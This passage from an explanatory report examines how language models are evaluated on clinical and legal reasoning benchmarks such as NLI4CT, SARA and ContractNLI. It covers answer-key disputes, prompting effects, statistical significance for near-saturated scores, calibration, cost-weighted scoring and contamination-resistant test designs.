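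The models' ranking also suggests that they apply the labels differently from the answer key. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was the weakest on the probes but the best on the risk items, scoring 25–27%. The much stronger o3 scored zero on the risk and compositional items under both prompts. A systematic error shared by the models could cause this, as Jullien and colleagues believe. But strong models would also score below weak ones if they converged on a defensible answer that the key marks wrong, while the weak model's answers varied enough that some matched the key.

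The prompts did little to prevent such a disagreement. Those for the main items asked for "the relationship between the statement and the premise" without defining the labels or mentioning outside knowledge, whereas the probe prompts told the models to use "established medical knowledge". A model that took the main prompts literally might judge a statement using only the information in the notes.

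With 40 items, chance could move the average by about 13 points either way, and a single item changes a family's score by ten points. Collecting ten answers to each item doesn't help much, because the models usually give the same answer. Jullien and colleagues call their conclusions indicative for this reason. The gap between probes and items is too large to be due to chance, but a flaw in one template can affect all ten of its items.

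### Telling the models how to reason

No one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models, or a reply to it. The closest is a September 2025 follow-up by Jullien, Xu and colleagues. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* doubled the benchmark to 80 items and gave four of the original models written rules for each family of items. The model first decides which family an item belongs to, then follows that family's rules. Two further steps check and correct the answer.

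| Family | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | With rules for each family | Best model with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 49% | 74% | 98% |
| Compositional grounding | 10% | 32% | 48% |
| Epistemic verification | 25% | 73% | 80% |
| Risk state abstraction | 30% | 67% | 81% |

(The first two columns of scores are averages over the four models.)

Better instructions more than doubled the models' average score, so the models don't have a fixed inability to reason about these cases. DeepSeek-R1's compositional score rose from 48% to 90% when the researchers told it which family an item belonged to. Jullien and colleagues take the gains as evidence that models can apply their knowledge when a prompt organises the reasoning.

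However, the rules also explain the answer key. Under the rules for causal items, an unsupported causal claim counts as a contradiction, a convention that the original prompt left out. Even so, the paper praises an answer of "neutral" on another causal item, where the premise lists only side effects and the statement is that the drug was effective.

The results for misclassified items suggest that explaining the key accounted for much of the improvement. When the models put an epistemic item in the wrong family, and so followed the wrong rules, they still scored 68–75%, against 21–32% with ordinary prompts. Rules for judging causes shouldn't teach a model how to weigh a doctor's opinion against a urine test. Something common to all the rules must have helped, perhaps the guidance on when to answer "contradiction". A direct test would be to give some models only the label definitions and others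 the definitions plus the reasoning steps.

In their 2025 study of prompts and fine-tuning on NLI4CT, Jullien and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt explained 44% of the variation in F1 that remained after allowing for the model and for fine-tuning. Some of this was a change in how readily a model accepted statements. When GPT-4o mini was prompted to criticise and revise its answer, its recall was 0.89 and its precision was 0.65. When it was prompted to translate the problem into symbols first, its medical knowledge was the same, but its recall was 0.73 and its precision was 0.83.

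Fine-tuning small models on 500 worked answers raised their F1 by 8 to 12 points. The best of them reached 0.73, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o mini. Training on labels alone lowered F1 by about two points. Five hundred answers about breast cancer trials can't teach a model much medicine, so the gain probably came from learning to use medical knowledge it already had. Some of the gain came from better formatting, since the models sometimes gave no valid label before fine-tuning.

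### Faithfulness and consistency on NLI4CT

The altered statements in the 2024 edition of NLI4CT also test application, through the scores for faithfulness (changing the answer when the meaning changes) and consistency (keeping it when only the wording does). These are some of the contest results that Jullien and colleagues published:

| Team | Model | F1, original statements | Faithfulness | Consistency |
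|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Lisbon | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Edinburgh | GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR 10.7B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| YNU-HPCC | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Concordia | BART, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Edinburgh had the highest faithfulness score in the contest, and NYCU-NLP had the highest consistency score. Lisbon tied for first on F1 but came 11th on faithfulness and 15th on consistency, and the team acknowledge in *Lisbon Computational Linguists at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) that their method isn't robust to altered statements. Among the ten entries with the highest F1, the rank correlation between F1 and consistency was −0.12, so F1 did not predict which of these systems would handle new wording well.

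The published consistency scores don't seem to follow the official definition. Concordia's F1 and faithfulness are what one would expect from a system that almost always answers "entailment". Such a system should score close to 1 on consistency, but Concordia's published score is 0.39.

That score makes sense if the contest counted correct labels rather than unchanged answers. According to *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), 864 of the 5,000 altered statements have a new label. Between 1,500 and 1,724 of the other 4,136 are entailments, so a system that always answered "entailment" would be right on 36% to 42% of the statements that kept their label.

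If the scoring worked this way, a system that always answered "contradiction" would get perfect faithfulness and a consistency of 0.58 to 0.64, only slightly below the average entry's 0.67. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues' warning about high faithfulness would then apply to consistency too, since a bias towards "contradiction" would raise both scores.

Much of the lost consistency came from statements with an unrelated medical definition attached. FZI-WIM's best system scored 0.57 on these, compared with 0.80 on paraphrases. If it had scored 0.80 on both, its overall consistency would have been 0.81 instead of 0.73.

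The task's design may have contributed to these mistakes. The organisers expected systems to exempt the added definitions from NLI4CT's closed-world assumption, but a system that checked every part of the statement against the report would not find the definition there and might answer "contradiction". Step-by-step reasoning lowered the team's score on these items from 0.66 to 0.58, which is consistent with more careful checking being part of the problem.

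Faithfulness and consistency scores on NLI4CT don't seem to have been published for newer models. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on general logic. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but their answers stayed consistent across rewordings for only 86.6% and 60.3% of the questions. Turning on reasoning mode raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4%. Most of GPT-5.4's inconsistency came from questions about quantifiers such as "all" and "some". With those questions excluded and reasoning on, its consistency was 97.7%.

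### Clinical tests of 2026 models

Recent clinical tests show a similar gap between having knowledge and using it, though none repeats the paired design. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten current systems in Chinese. Each correctly answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines. On cases built from real laboratory reports, where the systems had to identify the clinical problem themselves, they earned only 18% to 45% of the available points.

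Those two figures aren't directly comparable. The guideline questions were multiple choice, while the cases required written answers marked against doctors' checklists, and two models scored higher when the team asked them for longer answers. The breakdown within the laboratory cases is better evidence because the format is the same throughout. The systems earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant clinical information, 37% for applying evidence to the patient and 16% for recommendations. They also earned 17% for matching the case to published evidence, but that required naming a source, so a system could use the right rule and still lose those points.

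Missing knowledge is still a problem for some models. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026), most failures in every version of the medical model tested were knowledge errors. Training on textbook-style material increased the share of reasoning errors, while training on clinical cases reduced both the total number of errors and the share due to missing knowledge. The balance between having knowledge and applying it seems to depend on how a model is trained, so it probably doesn't reflect a fundamental limit.

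*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the labelling problem of the 2025 benchmark by separating "no" from two kinds of undecided case, those where the record lacks data and those that remain medically ambiguous. Sixteen systems investigated 750 cases drawn from hospital records and gave the right verdict on 65% to 76% of them. All were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have deferred than to defer when the record supported an answer. Some correct verdicts came from unsound investigations, and in the worst-affected system about one in five involved a prohibited shortcut.

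NLI4CT also supplies the relevant section of the trial report, whereas clinicians often have to decide what to look for. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on blood cancer cases in which they had to request the patient's data over three rounds. The best model was right 68% of the time. By the last round, the models were requesting only 26% of the available data, and they missed genetic results needed to choose a treatment. A 90% score on NLI4CT is good evidence that a model can check a claim against a passage someone else selected, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have asked for that passage.

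## Measuring progress when scores bunch near the top

A model that improves from 94% to 97% on a test gains only three points but makes half as many mistakes. The same gain from 50% to 53% removes just 6% of the mistakes. For a lawyer who has to correct the model's work, the proportional drop in mistakes matters more than the gain in points. Near the top of the scale, however, that drop is calculated from very few test items.

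Wrong labels can hide part of an improvement. Suppose an older model scores 94% and a newer one scores 97%, which halves the measured error rate. If 2% of the labels are wrong and both models lose those points, their real error rates are 4% and 1%, so the newer model has removed three-quarters of the real errors. If 3% of the labels are wrong, it has removed all of them.

Whether chance could explain a gap depends on the number of items. The table applies the textbook standard error (α = 1 in the saturation index) and the usual 95% standard to scores around 94% to 97%:

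| Items | Example | Mistakes at 94% | Mistakes at 97% | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | SARA's yes-or-no test cases | 6 | 3 | 5.7 points |
| 272 | SARA cases in the 2026 results | 16 | 8 | 3.5 points |
| 2,091 | ContractNLI test pairs | 125 | 63 | 1.3 points |

A gain from 94% to 97% accuracy halves the errors, but it could still be due to chance with either number of SARA cases. A gain of that size reaches statistical significance with about 370 items, and a test needs about 750 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

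### Comparing two models on the same items

The textbook formula treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. When both answer the same items, the items that both get right or both get wrong have no effect on the gap. Let b be the number of items that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. The gap d and its standard error are then

d = (b − c)/n

SE(d) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

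On SARA's 272 yes-or-no cases, Gemini 3 Pro made 14 mistakes and GPT-5.1 made 17. Suppose they shared seven of them, so that Gemini alone was right on 10 cases and GPT-5.1 alone on 7:

- d = 3/272 = 1.1 points
- SE(d) = √(17 − 9/272)/272 = 1.5 points
- 95% range: −1.9 to 4.1 points

Kordjamshidi and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the two models shared, but Gemini's lead would be unreliable whatever the overlap. In the strongest case for Gemini, all 14 of its mistakes are among GPT-5.1's 17, and it is right on the only three cases where the two models disagree. Two equally good models would split three disagreements this unevenly a quarter of the time, the same chance as three coin tosses all landing the same way.

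Whether GPT-5, in fifth place with 20 mistakes, is reliably worse than Gemini depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If GPT-5 missed every case Gemini missed plus six more, the chance of a result that one-sided between equally accurate models is 3%, and the gap is reliable. If GPT-5 got just one of Gemini's missed cases right, then seven cases favor Gemini and one favors GPT-5, and the chance rises to 7%. Publishing each model's answer to each case would settle the question without further testing.

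ContractNLI needs a further adjustment, because a model that misreads one definition can get several of a contract's 17 hypotheses wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, allowed for this by resampling whole contracts. They drew 5,000 random samples of 123 contracts, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap between two models for each sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 14 more correct answers than the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash, a lead of 0.67 points. The middle 95% of the resampled gaps ran from −0.72 to 2.10 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The unpaired formula would have given a range of about 2.3 points either way, instead of 1.4.

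Asking the same question several times doesn't add independent items. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11 points lower when the prompt asked for the target answer last instead of first. The 90 pairs of answers came from only 30 contracts. Treating the pairs as independent gives a range of 3 to 19 points for the drop, while resampling contracts gives 1 to 23.

### Similar scores with different mistakes

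Zhang and colleagues tested ten systems on the full ContractNLI test set, including several leading proprietary models. The best five are within 1.4 points of one another, and all score below the fine-tuned BERT from 2021 (87.5%). Their scores bunch well below the top of the scale, but they differ considerably in which labels they get right:

| Model | Accuracy | Entailments found | Contradictions found | "Not mentioned" recognised | Cost per contract |
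|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 91.7% | 61.4% | 79.4% | 0.8 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6% | 90.0% | 71.4% | 77.4% | 1.2 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5% | 91.3% | 63.2% | 77.9% | 0.1 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4% | 90.5% | 55.0% | 80.4% | 1.1 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 93.6% | 74.5% | 71.0% | 9.2 cents |

Claude Sonnet 5 gives 12 more correct answers than GPT-6 Astra. It correctly identifies 85 more cases where the contract doesn't address the point, but it misses 43 more contradictions and 30 more entailments. A lawyer looking for clauses that break company policy would do better with Astra, despite its lower overall accuracy.

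A single model can also change many of its answers while barely changing its score. On 30 development contracts, Qwen-3.5-4B labeled 87 of 510 pairs differently when it received the hypotheses one at a time instead of together. It corrected 34 mistakes and made 38 new ones, so it got only four fewer pairs right.

### Reading the remaining mistakes

When a strong model gets an item wrong, the item may be hard, its label may be wrong, or the text may allow more than one answer. The score is the same in all three cases, so someone has to read the item to find out which applies. Even if several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, that doesn't prove the label is wrong, because the models may share a misreading.

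Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of why the informative part of a test shrinks. They define a test's validity as

B = Σ wⱼ · φ(θⱼ − c) · (1 − zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the items. Here wⱼ is the weight of item j, θⱼ its difficulty, c the ability of the leading models, and zⱼ how far the item has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability and falls off on both sides, because an item that every model gets right can't separate them, and neither can one that every model gets wrong. As c rises, the easy items drop out and the sum depends on a hard remainder. The random error in a score is proportional to 1/B, so scores become noisier as well.

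Scores on SARA already bunch near the top. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 missed at most 31 of the 272 cases between them, so both were right on at least 241. Only the remaining cases can show a difference between the two models.

The model assumes that difficult items are sound. But an item with a wrong label looks like the hardest kind, because better reading never solves it. On a test of 200 items with four wrong labels, a system that scores 80% makes 40 apparent mistakes, and the wrong labels cause four of them, or 10%. At 95%, they cause four of ten, or 40%. Esposito and Zhang also expect hard items not to leak, since specialists write them in controlled settings. That doesn't apply to SARA, where the easy and hard cases are in the same public download.

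*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tests whether models understand terms with a special meaning in a particular contract or community, shows how unreliable the official answers can be on the remaining items. An item-by-item review of 27 disputed answers supported the official answer in only 10. In 14, the question was invalid or the source text didn't settle it, and three were borderline. For the contract dataset CUAD, the official answer held up in two of nine cases. One question treated a removal as mandatory although the contract merely permitted it. The rate of faulty items across the whole test is presumably much lower, but the disputed items decide rankings near the top.

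Zhang and colleagues' results suggest which ContractNLI items to read first. They took one hypothesis from each of 93 contracts and asked each of four systems about it 12 times, varying the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong answer all 12 times for six of the 93, GPT-5.6 Terra for eight and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 11. Jev, a low-cost system that picks from fixed options, did so for 17. A majority vote over three answers can't correct these mistakes, and it changed accuracy by about a point at most. The official label was "not mentioned" for 13 of Jev's 17. The team scored answers against the original labels without new human review, so some of the repeated answers counted as wrong may be correct.

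On SARA, a tax lawyer would need to read only Gemini's 14 mistakes, looking mainly for flaws in the English wording that could mislead a careful reader.

### Evidence, abstention and confidence

Evaluators can get more information from the same items by asking for more than a label. For example, they can score how well a model selects the evidence passages in ContractNLI and NLI4CT. A model can't do this well by guessing because it has to choose from dozens of candidates. Most recent evaluations of ContractNLI don't score evidence selection.

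Evidence scores, though, depend on the matching rule, such as whether half of the right sentence counts. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a case study of one public model, documents how the reported performance changed with the matching rule. It also separates how many relevant passages the model finds from how much unnecessary text a reviewer has to read.

Another option is to let the model decline to answer. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, had models translate each ContractNLI item into logical facts twice. Their system answered only if the two translations agreed and a further check found support in the contract. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models Seed and DeepSeek scored 79.6% and 79.9%. Under the stricter procedure, Seed answered 93.0% of the items and DeepSeek 79.9%, and both were right on about 88% of the items they answered. The error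 counts suggest that the two models weren't tested on the same number of items, so the comparison is loose.

The check against the contract also withheld correct answers. For DeepSeek, it stopped 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both attempts agreed, along with 51 correct ones. The check is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 1.8 times as bad as no answer (114 answers withheld to avoid 63 mistakes). For Seed, it stopped 8 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, so the threshold rises to 2.75.

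Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration, which matters because users need to know which answers to check. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models for their confidence, but whether a model gives the same answer 12 times is a rough substitute. When Claude Sonnet 5 did this, it was right 92% of the time. Jev did it more often but was right only 80% of the time.

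Calibration is harder to measure as scores rise, because it depends on how mistakes are distributed across confidence levels, and there are few mistakes to count. Wrong labels also make a model look overconfident when it is confident and correct.

### The cost of a wrong tax bill

Some mistakes cost much more than others, which accuracy ignores. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, put a price on each answer to SARA's 100 questions about tax owed:

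- If the answer is too high, the cost is the amount overpaid.
- If it is too low by more than SARA's original tolerance (at least $5,000), the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If the system declines to answer, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes.
- Otherwise the cost is zero.

For Alice and Bob, who owe $10,598, an answer that is $1,000 too high costs $1,000, while one that is $4,000 too low costs nothing. The averages below come with 90% ranges:

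| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answering | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 ± 288 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answering | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 ± 226 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two direct answers that must agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 ± 60 |
| o3, direct answering | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 ± 2,638 |
| o3, translation to Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 ± 22 |
| Always declining | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |

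In this version, the model translates both the tax rules and the facts into Prolog, and the system declines to answer if the program doesn't run. GPT-5 answering directly and o3 with Prolog get almost the same number of answers right, but GPT-5's average cost is six times as high and slightly more than the cost of always sending the taxpayer to a professional. DeepSeek-R1 gets fewer answers right when two attempts must agree, but its cost falls by more than two-thirds.

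The measure is useful for decisions but poor at ranking models, because a few huge overstatements can dominate an average over 100 cases. GPT-5's range of $11 to $587 includes o3's $47. The prices are also debatable, since a taxpayer who underpays by $4,000 still owes the money and may face interest or an audit.

### Tests of whole tasks

Many researchers have moved on to tests that resemble a professional's job. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do the last check of a contract before signing. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing errors such as misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language, and the model has to find them. Models still have plenty of room to improve on this test. Only one leading model had a macro average recall above 0.60, so the others missed at least 40% of the errors in an average category.

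Recall doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model could raise its score by flagging more text. It is also unclear how well planted errors represent natural ones. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents an open model for Japanese law, reports that training a model to spot planted problems didn't help it with checklists drawn from expert commentary. The open models found 17% to 27% of the points on those checklists, while Claude Opus found 47.5%.

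Performance on short legal questions is a poor guide to performance on longer tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested ten large models on *LegalBench* and on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, where models carry out legal work as agents. Scores ranged from 76.8% to 84.3% on *LegalBench* and from 55.5% to 86.9% on the agent tasks. The model with the highest *LegalBench* score had the lowest agent score, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about −0.16. Among five smaller models, Gemma 4 31B also had the highest *LegalBench* score (83.1%) and the lowest agent score (34.2%). A low agent score may reflect trouble with tools and long sessions more than weak legal reasoning, and a single total can't separate the two.

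Whole tasks are also harder to score cleanly than yes-or-no questions. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) had models turn passages of French tax and benefits law into Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. The best model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, produced valid code for 93.3% of the 89 test passages. Its CodeBLEU score, which measures similarity to code written by experts, was 61.2 out of 100.

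Similarity to the experts' version is an imperfect measure of correctness. In one case, the model lost marks for writing that a rule applied up to and including 30 April 2023, where the experts had written "before 1 May 2023", which means the same thing. In another, it lost marks for getting dates wrong that weren't in the passage it had been given. Running the code on test cases would be fairer, but few tests are available, and they check only whole programs. SARA avoids this problem because every case has one correct amount.

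New tests can also be imprecise. With 89 passages, the 90% range for the best CodeBLEU score is about five points either way, so the test can't distinguish the top-scoring model from one half its size that scored 58.1.

### Retiring, keeping or renewing a test set

People often keep quoting a saturated test's rankings when the differences between models' scores are no larger than chance would produce, which is a good reason to retire the test. But retiring it can also discard parts that are still useful. SARA's questions about how much tax is owed, for example, still separate models that its yes-or-no cases can't tell apart. ContractNLI would be an even worse candidate for retirement, because the best recent models' answers still differ from about one label in six, and nobody has established how many of those labels are wrong.

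A saturated set can instead serve as a regression check, a test that developers rerun to make sure an update hasn't broken anything. Chen and colleagues kept a low-cost set of tests for this purpose while retraining open models for legal work. High scores help here because a new mistake is easy to notice on a case that every earlier version got right. Developers have to compare individual answers, since new mistakes and corrections can cancel out in the total score. A pass is less informative than a failure, because a model may remember leaked answers even after its reasoning has got worse.

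A saturated benchmark can be renewed with new items that test the same skill. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert contradictions into contracts from ContractNLI and CUAD, and experts reviewed the results. The models they tested often missed subtle contradictions and had even more trouble explaining the legal problem. With new items, models no longer benefit from leaks of the old ones, but their scores can't be compared with earlier scores unless someone reruns the older models, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn them. Esposito and Zhang argue that items hard enough to separate the leading models become more expensive as models improve, and that private developers will produce too few because whoever pays for them receives only part of the benefit.

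Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, propose keeping the old items and correcting the model during the test. Their method slightly changes the model's internal representation of each question so that its answers move towards those of a less contaminated reference model, usually an earlier version. Evaluators need access to the model's internals, which rules out most proprietary systems. Pulling a model towards its earlier version could also hide some of its real improvement.

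*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) proposed tests that anyone could run, unlike a private test set, but that no developer could train on. When a language model reads a question, it stores intermediate results for each word in each layer. It needs only these results and its internal state at the last word to start answering, but ordinary training on the question requires the words themselves. The organisers would therefore publish the intermediate results and the correct answers, and keep the questions secret.

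Each model stores its results in its own format, so evaluators would have to translate them from the format of the organisers' model. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that different models' internal representations are similar enough to make this possible. But a translation error would look like a reasoning error, and on a test where the leaders are two points apart, even a small loss could change their order. Because only a sample of the questions would be public, outside readers also couldn't check every item for wrong labels.

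For statutes, freshly generated tests like Blair-Stanek and colleagues' invented statutes offer similar protection, and anyone can read the items afterwards.
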